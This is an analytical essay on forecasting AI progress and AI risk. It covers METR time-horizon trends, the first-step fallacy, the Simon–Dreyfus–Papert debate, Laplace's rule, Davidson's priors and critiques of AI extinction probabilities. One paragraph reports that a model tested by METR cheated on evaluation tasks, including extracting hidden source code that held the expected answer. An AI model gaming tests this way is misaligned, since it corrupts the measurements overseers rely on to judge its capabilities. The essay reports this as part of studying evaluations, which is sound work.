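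People easily misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The agent's success rate of one half is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays come to each task without background knowledge, so the comparison is with a new employee and not with somebody who knows the project. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

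In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Release | Old tasks | New tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
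| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The trend changed between the two columns even though the models were the same. Estimates for the oldest models fell and estimates for the newest rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The lengths of the longest tasks were also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

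The window matters even more. In the new data the horizon doubled every 196 days if the series starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. A person who works full time puts in about 167 hours a month, or 10,020 minutes. Going from 320 minutes to 10,020 takes

log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5 doublings.

Starting from November 2025, a doubling time of 89 days puts a one-month horizon in early 2027, and a doubling time of 196 days puts it in mid-2028. The uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon changes the date less than the choice of doubling time does. At the faster rate, the date moves to late October 2026 if its true horizon was at the top of the confidence interval, and to about the beginning of May 2027 if it was at the bottom.

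METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which changed its estimates again. This matters little for the forecast, since even cutting the 320-minute figure by 20% would delay the date by only a month or two. A more serious problem is that the tasks have become too easy to measure the most capable models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May the tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

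Cheating made the measurements harder still. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

In November 2026, METR published a new measurement that used much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this is much closer to the fast projection. Doubling every 89 days from November 2025 would give a horizon of about 48 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while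 doubling every 196 days would give about 15. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again. Starting from 40 hours in September and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month around April 2027.

Another way of measuring the same models gives a much slower trend. Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without it on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. Both trends can be real, since METR's figures are relevant to whether agents will do long projects and the no-CoT figures to how much a model could plan without leaving a written trace.

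### Whether the cause will stay the same

METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This is reasonable as statistics, but any real-world exponential trend ends at some point. Forecasters cannot tell in advance from the data when that will happen, so they need to know what is driving the trend.

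One candidate is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can quickly raise that share tenfold from 1% of its computing budget, but not from 50%. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to about a tenfold increase each year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

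The cause of the trend may also have changed in a way that makes progress faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of capabilities (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI assistance.

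If that is correct, AI progress is now speeding itself up, and a forecast with a fixed doubling time could underestimate future progress. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites a rival analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending slows.

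### Benchmark tasks and real work

The other weak point is the measure, because benchmarks contain tasks that a program can score, and much real work can't be scored that way. Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. People had expected a gap, because an expert who knows a project might finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but both gaps are much larger than that.

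Naam also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support this more at the 80% level than at the 50% level. A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to the company's 2026 success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, treated as typically three and six hours long, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months. In the same fit, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones.

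That fit uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data. Higher spending may also explain part of the rise. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents went from doing half a working day of labour per researcher per day to doing 5.7 working days. Some of that extra labour may have gone into longer runs or repeated attempts at the same task.

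As Naam recognises, a large gap between performance on the benchmark and on real work does not refute a forecast of fast growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. The lag would be many years if performance on real work at 80% success improved as slowly as it apparently did between March and October. Reliability on short, ordinary tasks is therefore one of the most useful things to measure next.

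### The first-step fallacy

All of these forecasts assume a continuous path from present skills to the ones in question. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s, thought that his colleagues had assumed this without justification. In a 1960 survey, quoted at length in Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he recalls that researchers solved many problems in the first year and came to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

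The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to take early success at a task as evidence that the same route leads to the final goal. His 1965 report describes a man trying to reach the moon by "inching up those last branches toward the top of the tree." The climber can truthfully report progress at every step, and a graph of his height would rise steadily.

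The fallacy is a fault in an argument, so pointing it out does not show that the goal is unreachable. Bar-Hillel went further and argued that no program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen", when the sentence follows a description of a child finding his toy box. He thought this needed general knowledge that nobody could put into a machine. Language models, which learned from huge quantities of text and owe little to the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s, now handle the sentence easily. Bar-Hillel was right that work on those dictionaries would not lead to good translation, but wrong to conclude that no other method could.

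Some evidence can help to distinguish progress that will reach its goal from progress that will stall. One test is whether success extends to the problems that people considered hardest before anyone tried them. Machine translation in the 1950s failed this test because it succeeded only on easy problems. Another test is whether progress continues when researchers stop increasing their effort, or at least keeps pace with their spending. It also helps to know what the goal requires, as rocket engineers did, but nobody knows this for machine agency.

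METR's November tests were partly about the first kind of evidence. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's tests of judgement, models also had to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

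Progress on checkable tasks seems not to carry over to judgement here, but this is only one measurement. If models get better at judging arguments over the next year while their horizons lengthen, the two skills are probably connected, and the trend in checkable tasks is evidence about other tasks too. If horizons keep doubling and judgement doesn't improve, Bar-Hillel's warning applies. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the Russian report on the company's agents thought he was still better than the models at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

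### Simon, Dreyfus and Papert

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist who was one of the founders of AI, said that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

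None of this happened by 1967. The chess prediction came true in substance in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, though people had posed it. Whether critics have accepted computer music is a matter of taste. Most psychological theories are still not programs.

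Simon and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs, but they had very little to extrapolate from. Dreyfus noted that a 1956 program at Los Alamos had played poor but legal chess on a small board. The program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw still had errors when they reported on it, and in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Dreyfus also disputed a reviewer's claim that a geometry program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Pappus had published the same proof around the year 300.

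Simon's case therefore shows that an expert's impression of rapid progress can be badly wrong about dates, even when the expert built the machines. It is only weak evidence against using measured trends, because he had none. Later chess programs played people in rated tournaments, and their ratings provided a measured trend. Ray Kurzweil, whose graphs Nordmann criticised, used those ratings to predict in 1990 that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000, and he was right. But he also predicted that by 2009 people would produce most of their texts by dictating to computers, and they did not.

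In his report, the sceptic Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and he offered an explanation. People notice things at the edge of attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and he thought digital computers could do none of these. He therefore expected them to succeed at drill and at simple formal problems such as draughts, make only limited progress in chess and Go, and fail at riddles, understanding language and recognising varied patterns. He concluded that "the boundary is near".

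The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It separates three claims that Dreyfus had conflated. The first is that machines have some limit in principle, which Papert considered either vague or trivial, since people have limits too. The second is that the field had stagnated. Papert replied that Dreyfus had no way of measuring progress and cited mostly old work, and he compared AI to aviation, where pioneers built whole aeroplanes but their successors each worked on a small part. The third is that the limit lay close to what machines had already achieved.

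Papert's strongest objection to this last claim concerns the size of computers. Even if every failure so far showed that the tasks were too hard for the machines people had used, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny ones of the 1950s. Turing had warned against the same mistake in 1950, when he attributed the limitations of known machines to their small storage.

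Papert also challenged Dreyfus's claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He arranged a game between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had made no prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus's method had just failed. If it was not significant because it had yet to become world champion, then the supposed limit lay beyond what most people can do, and saying that programs were "near" it meant very little.

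Later events contradicted Dreyfus on the limit of what digital computers could do. They beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and they now translate, recognise faces and explain riddles. Later events gave more support to his criticism of the method. Deep Blue, which won at chess, relied on examining about 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how a person plays, but the systems that mastered Go, images and language learned from examples instead of following rules written by people. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought that such problems might need a computer in which single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions", a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus did not foresee that people would run such networks on ordinary digital machines.

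In 1965, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to when a computer would beat the world chess champion, since that took another thirty years. Papert was a better guide to what was possible, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both cite this episode in their favour.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

People remember Simon's and Dreyfus's forecasts because they were clearly stated and strikingly wrong. A collection of famous errors can support either side, depending on who collects it, and can't show how often each kind of forecaster is wrong. A fair test has to count every answer to a list of questions chosen in advance.

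In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, to predict many events, and in 2025 it scored the early results. Four of the questions were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to what happened, and the specialists about 25%. For the gold medal, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

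Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both overestimated progress in cutting the cost of green hydrogen, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. But the evidence on AI comes from only four questions, and these are not independent, since one unexpected burst of progress in language models would make a forecaster wrong about all of them.

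*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, at first erred in the opposite direction by predicting progress that was too fast. When GPT-5 came out that August, one commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the best score on a programming benchmark was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. The forecasters graded their own predictions early in 2026 and found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

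Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, according to the chart that Naam reproduces, so a level that had seemed far out of reach arrived only a few months late. In November the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speed-up of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. The same month, Naam calculated that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. These verdicts are compatible because each concerns a different quantity, which is why a single overall grade for a forecast with many parts can mislead.

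Specialists who work with the data every day have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. A METR researcher made predictions in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher considered the predictions for software engineering "much too conservative". If the November figure of about a working week is correct, the long-run trend underestimated the horizon by at least half. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

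Scored forecasts since 2022 give some support for adjusting new forecasts upward, especially for benchmark scores and checkable tasks, because forecasters have tended to guess too low. But this correction is itself an extrapolation, since it assumes that whatever made forecasters underestimate progress in these years will continue. Someone who had studied AI forecasts in 1967 would have concluded that forecasters guess too high.

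## Putting a probability on something that has never happened

Forecasters can score predictions about benchmarks because new results arrive every few months. Nobody has a comparable track record for predicting machines that are agents in the demanding sense, or a catastrophe in which AI kills everyone, because neither has happened. People still assign probabilities to both, and their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because they disagree about how much to conclude from neither having happened so far.

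### When absence of evidence counts

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence when you would probably have seen the thing if it were there. If you open a fridge and see no milk, that is good evidence that there is none, but glancing at a field and seeing no moles is almost no evidence that there are none, since moles stay underground.

The philosopher Elliott Sober explains the difference in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Dividing one of these probabilities by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it does so. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*,

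odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

Sober's main example concerns fossils. Suppose that an animal intermediate between two species certainly existed if they share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that if such an animal existed, biologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of it. The probability of finding a fossil is then 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.5% if they don't, so finding one doubles the odds of common ancestry. The probability of finding nothing is 99% if they share an ancestor and 99.5% if they don't, so finding nothing multiplies the odds by about 0.995. The missing fossil is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but it is negligible.

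The same calculation applies to the sceptic who says that machines will not become agents because no machine is one now. Suppose two people both start with a 50% chance that people will eventually build a machine agent in the demanding sense. One thinks that if such machines are coming at all, there was a 20% chance of having one by 2026. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8, and her estimate falls to 44%. The other thinks there was a 90% chance of having one by now, so his ratio is 0.1 and his estimate falls to 9%. They have seen the same evidence but disagree about how early a machine agent should have appeared. A sceptic who relies on the absence of machine agents therefore needs a reason to think that they should have appeared by now.

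The fact that humanity has never died out needs separate treatment because nobody could have observed its extinction. This problem is called an observation selection effect.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to turn a run of identical results into a probability. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how confident this person should be that it will rise tomorrow. The same method works for a run of failures.

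Let *p* be the chance of success in any one year, and assume that it is the same every year but unknown. To represent complete ignorance, Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaging this over all the values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1).

The chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is likewise 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that *m* more failures will follow the *n* that have already happened, which is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). Subtracting this from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years:

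*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Suppose that success means building AGI and that nobody has done it yet. AI began as a field in 1956 with a workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there had been 70 years of failure. The chance of success within the next 25 years is then 25/96, or 26%.

Someone could also start counting in 1863, when Butler published his newspaper letter about machines. That gives 163 years of failure and a chance of 25/189, or about 13%. Another option is to start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to adopt the method. That gives only 14 years of failure and a chance of 25/40, or about 63%.

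So the choice of starting date can change the answer almost fivefold, and the rule doesn't specify which date to use. It is sensible to count only years in which people were trying to build AGI and had some prospect of success. That excludes 1863, since nobody then had an electronic computer. But someone who picks 2012 probably does so because they think neural networks are the right route to AGI. That belief may be correct, but Laplace's imaginary observer has no such knowledge, so the resulting 63% is no longer an estimate from ignorance.

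The rule also needs a clear definition of success. Under the minimal definition of agency, success has already occurred, and the academics who argue that AGI has arrived would say the same about AGI.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Before any failures have been observed, Laplace's assumption of total ignorance gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 10/11, or 91%, chance within ten years. No one familiar with research would have given the Dartmouth group a 50% chance of building a human-level machine by the summer of 1957.

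Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, corrected this for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on how much effort was going into AI and the news that nobody had built AGI yet, and asked what that person should believe. This person would know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

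Davidson also objected that the early predictions of Laplace's rule depend on the unit of time. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% counting in years, 99% in months, and 83% in two-year periods. The choice of unit matters much less after a long run of failures. Counting in months since 1956 still gives 26% for the next 25 years.

His solution was to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1/*N*, then in the version Davidson prefers, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* years is

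*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which gives 25/394, or about 6%, for the 25 years after 2026 if the count starts in 1956. The starting date now matters far less, as these chances of success by 2051 show:

| Count starts in | Years of failure | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 163 | 13% | 5% |
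| 1956 | 70 | 26% | 6% |
| 2012 | 14 | 63% | 7% |

Someone who already expected AGI to be hard when research began learns little from seventy years without it. If they put the chance of success in the first year at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is still far off. Anyone who assigns a probability much below 5% to AGI by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

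The result now depends mostly on the first-year chance. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives a 13% chance of success in the next 25 years, and 1/1,000 gives 2%. Davidson tried to narrow the range with four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate a base rate.

He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. The second class contained technologies that changed work and society as much as AGI might. There have been perhaps two in history, which suggested a ceiling of 1/130 on the first-year chance. Famous mathematical conjectures gave the best data, with about one in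 170 solved each year, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The last class was transformative technologies now in development. Giving each of them a good chance would implausibly predict several revolutions a decade, so he capped the first-year chance at somewhere between 1/300 and 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

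The calculation so far counts each calendar year as one attempt, however much work people do in it. Davidson therefore tried two other ways of counting. In the first, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. The field was growing by about 11% a year, much faster than research in general, so more attempts fit into each year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. In the second, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system so far. Chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. These trends and a later starting date raised the estimate to 15%.

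In 2021, Davidson combined the three methods, gave a 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. His calculation based on computing power cautiously assumed that the largest training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Correcting the assumption would not simply raise the estimate, because the extra computing power also counts as extra failed attempts.

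A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the model, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial" and that giving one a probability makes no sense. Davidson had already explained that the model treats research as a series of lottery draws only as a convenient way to spread probability over the total time the work might take. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

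The more serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that the person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do. He meant the result as a prior, and anyone who has seen the systems of 2026 should update it. Suppose their abilities are ten times as probable if AGI will arrive within 25 years as they are if it won't. An initial 6% then becomes about 40%. If the ratio is only two, it becomes about 12%. People who disagree about trends largely disagree about this ratio. Dreyfus's tree-climber would also show steady progress on a graph, so rising scores are strong evidence only to the extent that research heading for a dead end would be unlikely to produce them.

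### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert claims to know much more than a person in isolation and produces an extremely low probability by calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what such a number means. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An expert who calculates a probability, they argued, has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

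P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at, say, one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds only about one in a billion, so the reader should put the total risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

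One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone made an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

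Physicists have quoted probabilities far smaller than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of collider risks below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody can be that sure that their argument contains no mistake. But a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

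The correction also applies to confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument, if sound, implies a 99% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. The argument has many steps, and a sympathetic reader thinks there is a 60% chance that they all hold. If any step fails, she puts the risk at 5%. Her overall probability is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 61%. That is still alarming, but her doubts about the argument have raised her estimate of the chance of survival from 1% to about 39%. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry and say they stressed the upward correction only because they were studying very low estimates.

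Proofs that AGI is impossible need the same treatment. Such a proof sets P(*X* | *A*) at zero, but P(*X*) can still be substantial because the proof may contain a mistake. In 2024, Guerzhoy found a mistake in the intractability proof that van Rooij and colleagues had published that year. Anyone who had concluded from the proof that the probability of human-like AI was zero had left out this possibility.

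The formula cannot give us P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of *X* if the argument fails. For AI, estimating this probability usually means answering the original question without the argument.

### The case against AI risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction from AI. They object to governments using such forecasts, because a state that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They have no objection to the forecasts as an academic exercise.

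Inductive estimates rely on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can learn something from such classes. They think extinction from AI is much less like anything on record, and that we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

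A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a one in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. But North America lost roughly 70% of its genera of large mammals around the time people arrived, although a changing climate may also have contributed. Someone who compares humanity to an ordinary mammal species will therefore start with a probability of extinction several thousand times lower than someone who compares it to the mammoths. The second person can object that no earlier mammal had a technology like AI, and the first can object that the mammoths did not design the hunters and could not inspect them first.

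A reference class is useful to the extent that its cases share causes with the event being forecast, so people can use evidence to argue about which class to choose. The mammoth comparison, for instance, assumes that AI systems will compete with people for what people need, and evidence about the goals of AI systems bears on that. Until such questions are answered, Davidson's procedure of using several classes and reporting the spread is probably the best available, but averaging several poor comparisons does not make the resulting estimate reliable.

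Deductive estimates rely on a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, even though no one has recorded such an impact, because they know how impact frequency falls with asteroid size and can calculate how much dust an impact would raise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nothing comparable exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computing power as a human brain, but that assumption is far less secure than the physics of asteroids, and it can't be used to estimate whether people could control AGI.

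That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

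People normally decide which forecasters to trust by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this fails for rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she vastly overestimates the chance of a one-in-a-million event. The first is clearly better, but under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that he would get the better score.

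The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference between them. If they predicted the same events, about a hundred thousand would be enough by the same rule, and if those events all had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. A tournament of a thousand rare events would be difficult to organise but not absurd. It would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who is right about AI, since skill at predicting floods and coups may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument remains strong on this point.

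They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI.

### Probabilities implied by decisions

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That claim is also a judgement of probability about an unprecedented event, so their own objections apply to it.

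*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the best reply to the essay, extends this point to anyone who has to make a decision. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching, even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also one of the options.

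Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $20 trillion of damage. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × $10 trillion, so it pays for itself if *p* is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if *p* were lower than that, and one that adopts it for its benefits is acting as if *p* were higher, even if neither states a number.

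This reply doesn't apply if a government rejects the rule because it violates a right, since that decision implies nothing about *p*. Even when the decision depends on *p*, it shows only whether the government puts the risk above or below 0.1%, which doesn't support a claim to know that the risk is 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor can still insist that citizens deserve better reasons than a forecaster's hunch, but they would have to say what a government should do when its reasons for leaving AI alone are also hunches.

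*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people check who has been accurate about AI progress. This works for intermediate events, but for extinction itself, stating a number mainly helps others see and challenge what a policy depends on.

A probability can also be stated as a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe. CSET gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A single figure such as 5/12 would not distinguish this die from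 one whose sides had all been seen.

A range is often enough for a decision. Suppose someone thinks the risk in the earlier example lies between 0.01% and 5%. A safety rule that cost $500 million would pay for itself at any risk above 0.005%, so it would be worth having across the whole range. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10%, so it would not be worth having anywhere in the range. At $10 billion, the break-even risk is 0.1%, which falls inside the range, so the person needs either better evidence or a further principle to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a range of possible risks, which is close to this approach in practice.

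The end points of a range need as much justification as a single figure would. Someone who claims total ignorance and uses a range from 0 to 1 could never learn anything about the question. Evidence multiplies the odds, so a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0, a probability of exactly 1 stays at 1, and the range never narrows.

### What happened when the two sides worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people who have studied the same arguments about AI risk reach such different probabilities. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree, and described it in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Josh Rosenberg and his co-authors published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

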